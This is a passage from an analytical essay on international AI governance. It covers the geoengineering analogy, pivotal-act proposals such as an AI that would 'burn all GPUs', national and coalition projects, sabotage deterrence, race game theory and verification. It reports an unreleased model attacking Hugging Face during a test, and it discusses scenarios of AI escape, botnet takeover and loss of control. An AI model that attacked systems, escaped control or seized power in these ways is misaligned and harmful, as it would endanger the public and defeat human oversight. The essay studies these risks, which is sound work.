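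Other effects of AI are partly avoidable. A government can stop its own firms from replacing staff with AI, but those firms may then lose customers to foreign competitors that do replace staff. Loss of control over a superintelligence would be the hardest effect for a country to avoid on its own, because even a country that had never allowed AI within its borders would face much the same danger as the country that built the system.

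### Where the geoengineering analogy holds

The analogy holds best for building the most powerful systems. The equipment is expensive, a few suppliers control it, and the companies depend on governments that can overrule them. Horton and colleagues argue that aircraft makers could not defy their own states, and this applies fairly well to Anthropic, which obeyed the June order the evening it arrived. The analogy also holds for the worst outcomes, since no country can opt out of a changed climate or an uncontrolled superintelligence. In both cases, the actor willing to take the most extreme action can determine how much risk everyone else faces.

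The comparison with solar geoengineering is too pessimistic about models that stay on a company's servers. A government can order a developer to switch off such a model, whereas solar geoengineering may have to continue for decades to avoid a sudden rebound in temperature. Switching off a model can still cause a mild version of this "termination shock". Mythos 5's partners were using it to defend computer systems, and for at least two weeks in June they had to do without it while attackers kept whatever tools they had. The effect would be far worse in an economy that relied on AI for its hospitals and banks.

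The analogy misleads most on timing. An aerosol programme might begin gradually, but there would still be a first flight, and other countries could demand a say before it took off. The model that attacked Hugging Face had no equivalent to that first flight. A treaty requiring the world's agreement before any public release would not have applied to it, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The 2010 biodiversity decision on geoengineering exempts small studies in controlled settings, which is reasonable for a few kilograms of sulphur. If governments had copied that exemption into a rule for AI, OpenAI could have claimed it for the ExploitGym test.

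## May one actor use its lead to stop all the others?

Negotiating a treaty that also covered private use of AI might take longer than building a dangerous system. Some researchers have concluded that whoever first controls very powerful AI should use it to stop everyone else from building it. Others would give that job to the United States or to a group of democracies, or would rely on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's projects. All of these plans impose somebody's judgment on people who had no say in it. We can compare them by asking who authorised the act, who could reverse it, and what would restrain the winner afterwards.

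### The argument for a pivotal act

The best-known version is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its developers would get no second try. He also thinks no leader can stay ahead for long, because suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the large developers all held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

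On this view, a careful developer achieves little by building a safe but weak system, since a careless rival could still build a deadly one six months later. The developer has to stop every rival while there are still only a few. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that designs microscopic machines to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. He says he does not advocate this, and uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed, but thinks no AI too weak to be dangerous could stop every rival. An AI powerful enough to stop them could also kill everyone, so the plan depends on the developer making it safe first.

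The argument is strongest where small risks accumulate. Suppose six developers each have an independent 5% chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster within ten years is about 95%. If one developer stopped the other five and carried on alone, but was no safer than they were, the chance would fall to about 40%, which is much lower but still a serious danger.

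Yudkowsky does not think developers are on course to make such a system safe. He would accept one that performed a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction. If he is right about the alternative, that may be the better gamble, but nobody outside the project would have authorised it. The natural defence is necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks into a house to put out a fire. But while neighbours can see a fire, most people could not check whether a developer was right about its rivals' systems or about the safety of its own.

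### How the plan affects the planner

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that unsafe AI could cause extinction, and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first careful developer therefore has to attack the others. He argues that the developer will probably create other alarming capabilities before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

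Critch also worries about how years of planning would affect the developer. A company that intended to hack its competitors or destroy their hardware would have to hire people willing to do so. He expects such people to distrust other institutions and, as the team grew, one another. Once they had powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Employees who left would take the plan with them, and rivals who heard about it would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

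If Critch is right, planning a pivotal act can make the world more dangerous even if nobody carries it out. He argues this by reasoning about organisations rather than from historical cases, but the claim has some historical support, since fear of a German bomb drove the Allies to build their own. In 2022 he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the pivotal-act philosophy, although he had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated it.

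One commenter, John, answered that frightening demonstrations do not reliably lead to bans. Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though people understand plagues much better than they understand AI. He thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for rivals' reactions.

Taken literally, that means a lone developer is at least a hundred times as likely to succeed as an attempt at joint action. Joint action would then have at most a 1% chance of success even if the lone developer were certain to succeed, and at most 0.1% if the lone developer's chance were 10%. One failure to ban dangerous research is weak evidence for figures that low, especially as the superpowers did agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

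Another commenter asked what the developers would do the day after they destroyed the chips. Every government would treat them as an enemy, and countries would start rebuilding the factories. To stop them, the AI would have to defeat the world's armed forces, and the developers would in effect become a world government. John suggested that an AI could use propaganda to avoid provoking governments, or release machines that kept destroying new chips. Either method might make the act last, but would not let anyone outside the project reverse it or restrain the people who carried it out.

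### Dividing the work among many actors

Critch thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers planning and building them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

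If one company imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part, Critch would call it a pivotal process. The process would take more coordination, but the changes would arrive gradually, and no single developer would be threatening all the others. Governments could authorise the devices on their own territory and remove them if they did more harm than good.

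Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening mainly because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. He asked what violence Critch expected to use against them, and whether it would include killing political leaders who opposed the plan.

This is a fair challenge, and Critch's example does not answer it. A group of actors can coerce outsiders just as one actor can, and could do so by enforcing a treaty against countries that had not signed it. The devices might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a rogue AI. Still, if different governments controlled different parts of the system, more people would have to agree before anyone could abuse the whole of it.

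### An American national project

A government has legal authority that a company lacks. In a US national project, the government would bring AI developers together, stay ahead of other countries, build very advanced AI and use it to control AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, examines this scenario and bases it on the writing of Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

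The plan assumes that the United States can keep its lead, that the AI will do what the government wants, and that a lead in AI can become lasting dominance. Its supporters also have to believe that American control would be better than the likely alternatives. Barnett and Scher see some advantages in a single project, which could apply the same safeguards everywhere and make it harder for terrorists to get dangerous systems.

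They also list seven challenges, including avoiding a war, overcoming possible technical limits and preventing officials from using the project to seize power. If the project had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would have a 48% chance of meeting all seven. At 80% each, the chance would be 21%. The challenges are not really independent. For example, a longer lead would leave more time for safety work. But a plan can be unlikely to work even when each of its steps looks achievable.

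Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four strategies. In the table, "lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threatened sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

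These ratings are the judgments of an institute that favours a halt. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, so its low ratings partly reflect what would happen if it worked.

One objection to the national project is that other nuclear powers could refuse to be dominated. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough to protect them. Powerful AI might locate their submarines, attack the satellites that detect missile launches, or influence the people who operate the weapons. He is not sure that any of this is possible. But the more plausible these threats are, the more reason China and Russia would have to act before they lost their deterrent, so his reply also strengthens the worry about war.

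Congress could authorise a national project on behalf of Americans, and American voters could later remove the government that ran it. People elsewhere would have no say in either decision. By its own standard, the project would succeed only if other countries could not reverse the result. After that, they would depend on American law and self-restraint.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei would rather have a group of countries hold the lead. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority ("the stick") and share AI's benefits with countries that supported their strategy ("the carrot"). *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes this passage.

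Amodei gives more detailed terms in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Coalition members would share advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

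His company, Anthropic, argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, compared with an estimated lead of at least several months now. To secure it, governments would enforce export controls on chips more strictly and stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers to copy their abilities. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stronger controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

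One argument for a large lead is that it gives developers time to be careful and makes productive safety talks with China more likely, whereas a close race discourages safety testing. That is plausible, but a lead helps only if the leaders use some of it to slow down. A coalition that is 18 months ahead can spend a year on safety and still be six months ahead. But if American companies keep racing each other, they may spend none of that time on safety.

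In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. The strategy's biggest problem may be that it gives China's leaders so little reason to accept second place. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Amodei's strategy includes using AI to defeat censorship in autocracies, which would help to democratise them. Leaders who expect their rival's success to end their rule are likely to resist it, perhaps by racing harder or stealing technology they cannot buy.

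Amodei answers that a powerful autocracy with advanced AI could make its repression permanent, and that the coalition can become attractive enough for most governments to join. He may be right about most governments, but to join, China's leaders would have to give up methods that help keep them in power. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but there is good reason to look for independent evidence because the company would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

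A coalition is better than a national project in some respects. Elected governments would authorise it, and its members, as sovereign states, could leave or object to what the strongest member did. People outside the coalition would still have no vote. Amodei wants staying out to become less and less attractive, so the better his plan worked, the less freely the last countries would join.

### Deterrence by sabotage

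States might also stop one another from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology executive), calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Barnett and Scher describe a similar one. A state that fears its rival will gain a decisive advantage threatens to disable the rival's AI project, for example by hacking or bombing its data centres. The rival holds back because it expects this, and it makes the same threat in return. AI development then slows down even without a treaty.

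Each state has to be able to see and damage the other's projects. Barnett and Scher point out that security therefore has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival government. This may be possible while training requires many thousands of advanced chips. If developers could train equally capable models at small, hidden sites, the threat of sabotage would be a much weaker deterrent.

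Deterrence also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a state would gain G by winning the race and lose L if sabotage destroyed its project. It should hold back only if the chance of successful sabotage is greater than

G/(G + L)

If winning is worth ten times as much as the project, sabotage has to succeed at least 91% of the time to deter a rival. In nuclear deterrence, the possible loss is usually far greater than the gain. If it is ten times greater, a 9% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Comparisons with nuclear deterrence therefore probably overstate how stable AI deterrence would be, unless a saboteur can threaten something more valuable than data centres.

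But a threat to something more valuable makes war more likely. A country whose data centres have just exploded cannot be certain that the attacker will stop there. Supporters can reply that a clear and credible threat might never have to be carried out, and that states could say in advance which activities would provoke an attack. That would help, but nobody knows exactly when an AI system becomes decisive. A government might attack too early out of nervousness, or wait for proof until it could no longer act.

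An attacker can carry out sabotage without anyone else's consent, and countries too weak to threaten it would depend on the judgment of those that could. The main attraction of sabotage is that it leaves no winner for the rest of the world to restrain, since the target can usually rebuild and neither side gains control over the other.

### When a rival is about to deploy

A government may face this choice without having planned for it. Suppose its intelligence services are fairly confident that within two years a rival will be ready to deploy AI that could dominate other countries. The government can accept this, try to prevent it by force or pressure, or seek an agreement before the rival deploys.

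States have sometimes accepted a rival's gain in power. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States did not attack, although it still had far more bombs. But the United States kept its arsenal after the Soviet test, whereas a decisive lead in AI might leave other countries permanently subordinate. Most small countries would probably have to accept such a lead anyway.

Iran's nuclear programme shows how coercion can escalate. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by 2010, yet Iran kept enriching uranium. Sanctions helped produce a 2015 agreement that limited the programme, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Pressure and sabotage mostly delayed the programme, even against a country with no nuclear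 weapons. Neither the United States nor China could assume that the other would respond as weakly.

An agreement before deployment would have to cover both the system's safety and its uses. Even a perfectly obedient AI would frighten other countries if it obeyed a hostile army. Governments could probably agree easily on cancer research or cleaner energy, but not on weapons. Fundamental physics would be harder to classify because it might lead to both new energy sources and new weapons.

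The main problem is that the deploying state might break its promise once the AI had made it stronger, when it would have less reason to fear punishment. Its rival would need some continuing control over the system, such as a technical arrangement that lets certain computers run only with both governments' permission. After the Hugging Face attack, the agreement would also have to cover private use, and possibly training.

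Two years is a short time to arrange all this. The first American-Soviet agreements limiting strategic weapons took about two and a half years to negotiate, so governments would be wise to begin before they receive such a warning. In 2026, the American think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

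If the talks succeed, a pre-deployment agreement seems better than acceptance or coercion. The rival most likely to start a war would have agreed to the deployment and would keep some power to stop it. The rest of the world would still have to live with a bargain between two governments, but would probably prefer that to a war between them.

### Power in a few hands

Saying that a company or a country would win leaves open who would control its AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also worries about democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. Autonomous weapons pose a special danger because they might leave too few "fingers on the button". One person or a small group could command an army of drones without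 anyone else's cooperation.

People sometimes refuse orders, so a coup that needs many people is harder to carry out. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Real soldiers and officials influence one another, so the first figure is surely too low, but the protection from refusals still weakens greatly as fewer people are needed.

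A pivotal act or a successful national project would remove the winner's outside rivals at a time when it also needed fewer people to carry out its orders. Amodei worries that the winner's AI could help build its own successor, making the lead even harder to overcome. Keeping several rivals roughly equal would prevent any one of them from ruling the world, but he points out that each could still use AI to repress its own people.

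He suggests several limits within democracies. A court or legal panel could have the power to switch off autonomous weapons, and the law could ban their use against the country's own people. Anyone facing government action could have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. Companies could promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He also recommends independent oversight bodies like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and says companies should go further.

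These limits would have to be in place before anyone won, because a court cannot enforce an order against a group that controls the weapons and the police. They would also mostly protect the winner's own citizens. A person in Nigeria could not vote out an American government that had disabled every other country's AI projects, and would have little chance of stopping it in an American court.

An emergency shutdown of one dangerous system would be easier to justify than permanent control of all AI development. A government that disabled an escaped AI and then showed other countries its evidence would still have acted alone, but those countries could judge the decision and rebuild the system if it was wrong. If the same government disabled every rival project and kept its own, other countries would have to trust its future leaders as well as its present ones.

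## What are the arguments for and against international coordination?

If rivals agree to restrain themselves, no single actor has to stop the others by force. The usual objection is that each rival would gain by breaking the agreement. That depends largely on how much each thinks it would lose if an AI system built in a hurry went wrong.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between holding back and racing. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

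| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own.

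Now suppose that racing is dangerous for everyone, including the winner.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best to hold back if it expects B to hold back, because 3 is better than 2, and to race if it expects B to race, because 1 is better than 0. Mutual restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will.

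Which table applies depends on how much danger the developers believe they share. In the first table, suppose that both developers also expect to lose an amount d whenever either of them races, because a system that escaped control would harm them both. If d is less than 1, racing is still the better choice whatever the other does. If d is more than 1, mutual restraint becomes stable, and a developer should hold back when it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 1/d. This threshold falls as the expected loss rises, from 50% when d is 2 to 20% when d is 5, so a developer that expects a greater loss needs less trust in the other to hold back.

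But both sides have to fear the danger. If B thinks it is imaginary, B will race, and in these games A's best reply is to race too. A also has to know that B is afraid. This is a practical reason to show a rival evidence of danger, even when the evidence is embarrassing.

### When would a state want to pause?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence leads to the situation in the second table. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival.

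They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow. Rivals could match a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage would have to come from a sudden leap large enough to defeat nuclear deterrents. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of a system during a sudden leap, and a system that could defeat a superpower's army would endanger the country that built it. Even if the developers kept control, whoever commanded the system might have too much power for American democracy to survive.

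The argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually can reject the first, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The second assumption looks weaker. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Donald Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and has also called fear of AI a hoax. A president who wants to win the race and doesn't see its danger is playing the first game.

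*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* extends the analysis with a model of two rival states, one of them ahead. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The model produces four situations, depending on the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how sure the states are that anyone can build superintelligence.

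| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe too much to race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard is less afraid and sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |

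Suppose, as a simplification, that a state would certainly win by racing, but with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and would lose to a careful rival if it paused. If a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, then racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. The state should therefore pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 5.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Making defeat less bad would make it easier to pause. If the loser still got 0.3, perhaps because it shared in new medicines, the threshold would fall to about 3.7.

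In the full model, states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and more tempted when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Recent progress may therefore have increased the temptation by making superintelligence look more attainable, while the accidents may have reduced it by making superintelligence look more dangerous.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that a stable pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. But its evidence comes largely from open letters and opinion polls, though presidents and party leaders decide whether to pause. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

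### How rivalry erodes safety

Developers can also race while taking some precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) ask how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

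Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the chance that the system works times how much the team minds losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its system would now be riskier, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Teams take more care when μ is high, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

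The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, differences in skill can count for twice as much as giving up all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

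Halving the enmity between teams or reducing their number from five to two cuts the risk substantially, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared technology and mergers. But having fewer teams can slightly raise the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill at μ = 4 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

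In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, information about rivals surprisingly increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is weaker evidence against openness between the United States and China than it seems, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. If an inspector confirms that a rival has stopped, a team has a reason to stop too, whereas learning that the rival is two months behind only gives it a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

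### Restraint by one company

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argues that the leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down. That is true, but the record suggests that a company struggles to hold back for long on its own.

Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had in effect committed Anthropic to accept the payoff of 1 in the first table while a rival received 4. It was probably better to withdraw the pledge openly than to let people rely on it and abandon it in a crisis. Still, Anthropic had made caution part of its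 identity, so companies that care less about safety are unlikely to keep a similar pledge.

Followers are also close behind. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, though the gap depends on the test. If the leading companies stopped for a year and open models kept improving at their current speed, the open models would catch up after four months and finish the year eight months ahead. In practice they would probably improve more slowly, because their developers learn from the leaders' published methods and train on answers from the leaders' models. Even so, a pause that leaves out the followers may delay AI progress by only months.

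Anthropic has since taken some smaller steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait over time. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between that and Anthropic's own 14 days gives some idea of how much further he thinks companies could go if they all had to.

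### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown. Two months later, Amodei made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly behaved might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

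Amodei wants to slow progress without halting it, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time to improve monitoring, testing, alignment (making models behave as intended) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors.

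His main competitors welcomed the proposal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk supported the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's alternative would not have addressed unreleased models, such as the main one behind the Hugging Face attack. The New Indian Express adds that none of the executives who endorsed the plan specified a pace, so their support did not commit them to any particular slowdown.

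In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for American legislation and repeated that a full pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Some critics thought this far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

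In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. One of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause is that authoritarian states might build AI first, and that reason disappears if they pause too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would still apply, but they are reasons to think a pause is unnecessary rather than impossible to arrange.

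### Obstacles in Washington and Beijing

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding coordination is close to impossible under existing conditions. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments see superintelligence as a prize that could give one of them an advantage the other could never match.

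The American position is weaker than it looks because domestic law can restrain OpenAI but not a developer in China. The United States needs China's cooperation to protect Americans from a system built there. China's position is harder to change because inspectors could steal model weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. An agreement would probably have to rely on checks that reveal what chips are doing without exposing the model.

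Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to a new international board to monitor financial stability. They also warn that countries' responses to COVID-19 were disjointed. They therefore want governments to prepare draft agreements and emergency procedures in advance.

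This prediction had an early test in summer 2026, when the Hugging Face attack helped change the minds of several chief executives but not of the US and Chinese governments, which matter most. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The crisis may have been too small, since nobody was hurt. But waiting for a larger one is risky if the first large failure might be irreversible.

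### Could a cheat escape detection?

Inspectors cannot count improvements to an algorithm the way they can count missiles from space. A column in The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing did not cover underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. Inspectors also cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is training an AI's successor, so the columnist concludes that Amodei's proposed speed limit needs a way to measure the speed of AI development, which nobody has built.

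However, inspections could deter cheating without catching every violation. In the first table, suppose B would notice A's cheating with probability q, early enough to start racing too. Cheating then gives A 4 if B misses it and 2 if B notices, or 4 − 2q on average. If q is above 50%, that is less than the 3 A gets from keeping the agreement. If undetected cheating gave A 10 instead of 4, q would have to be above 87.5%, so weak inspections may be enough to deter cheating for a modest advantage but not for a decisive one. In the second table, neither side gains by cheating even if nobody notices, so inspections mainly help each side trust the other.

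Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy, and that verification has historically worked under these conditions. This is plausible for a huge, dedicated state project, but less so for a company that serves customers and trains its next model in the same buildings.

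Evaluators inside the company could see more, but the company can still limit what they see and publish. Bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. According to thezvi, companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If American companies find it hard to open up to evaluators they chose themselves, Chinese companies will hardly open up to Americans.

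In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had changed over time and suggested using this to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. This measure would be useful, but inspectors would need to check that companies reported it honestly, and it would miss abilities that models gain in later stages of training.

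### Would the leader give up its advantage?

Many Americans who oppose a slowdown think it would help China. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition.

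The risk of losing the lead is a good argument against stopping alone, but the leader could keep its lead in a joint slowdown. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. If both countries slowed equally, the United States would still have about five times as much as China.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and recommends that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the second table, if the laggard got 1.5 from mutual restraint instead of 3, it would rather race alone for 2. The leader could threaten to make racing less attractive, as Salib suggests, or offer the laggard enough to make restraint worth more than 2.

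Amodei relies more on widening the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still supports chip controls on China. A columnist in The New Indian Express calls this a case of Subversion, in which the leader slows down and tries to stop the laggard from taking advantage. The columnist argues that the laggard will stop only when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, whatever happens to its chip supply. This is slightly overstated, because the lead in the model includes computing power. But Amodei's plan does call for China to cooperate while the United States tries to pull further ahead, and China may well refuse.

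A leader that wants a stable agreement will probably have to give something up, such as some of its export controls or exclusive access to the benefits. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the risk of a catastrophe, which would leave its lead worth very little.

### Would the rules protect the winners?

An Indian columnist notes in The New Indian Express that every measure meant to slow China also slows the countries behind it. Requiring a certificate before a powerful model can advance could lock in today's ranking. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually ends up serving the industry it covers, and a group of leading companies allowed to agree on a pace could look a lot like a cartel. According to the column, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI persuaded Trump in August to stop a proposed self-regulatory body because it would entrench the top three developers.

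Poorer countries may worry more about having no access to AI than about superintelligence. Wilkinson and colleagues report that many of them prioritize computing power and training data over regulation. The Korea Times reports that many "middle powers" want a say in the rules but lack the computing power to build rival models. By its figures, the United States, China and the European Union have about 95% of the world's AI computing capacity.

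An international agreement on AI would deserve suspicion if the leading countries kept using systems that they had forbidden to others. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty drew similar suspicion. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the other members agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. India called this discriminatory and never joined.

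The best reply is that the rules could apply only to the few developers who can build the most dangerous systems, and could bind the leaders first. A farmer in India would lose nothing from a limit on models that only three or four companies can train if he could still use the ordinary ones, and he would be safer from an uncontrolled system. The columnist himself doubts that the leaders have captured the regulators, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March. But a narrow limit can be widened later, so poorer countries would be wise to ask for a vote on changes and guaranteed access before they agree.

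### Could a global authority become a tyranny?

An organisation strong enough to stop anyone in the world from training a forbidden AI system might use that power for other purposes. Citizens can vote out a bad government or move abroad, but nobody could move away from a world authority.

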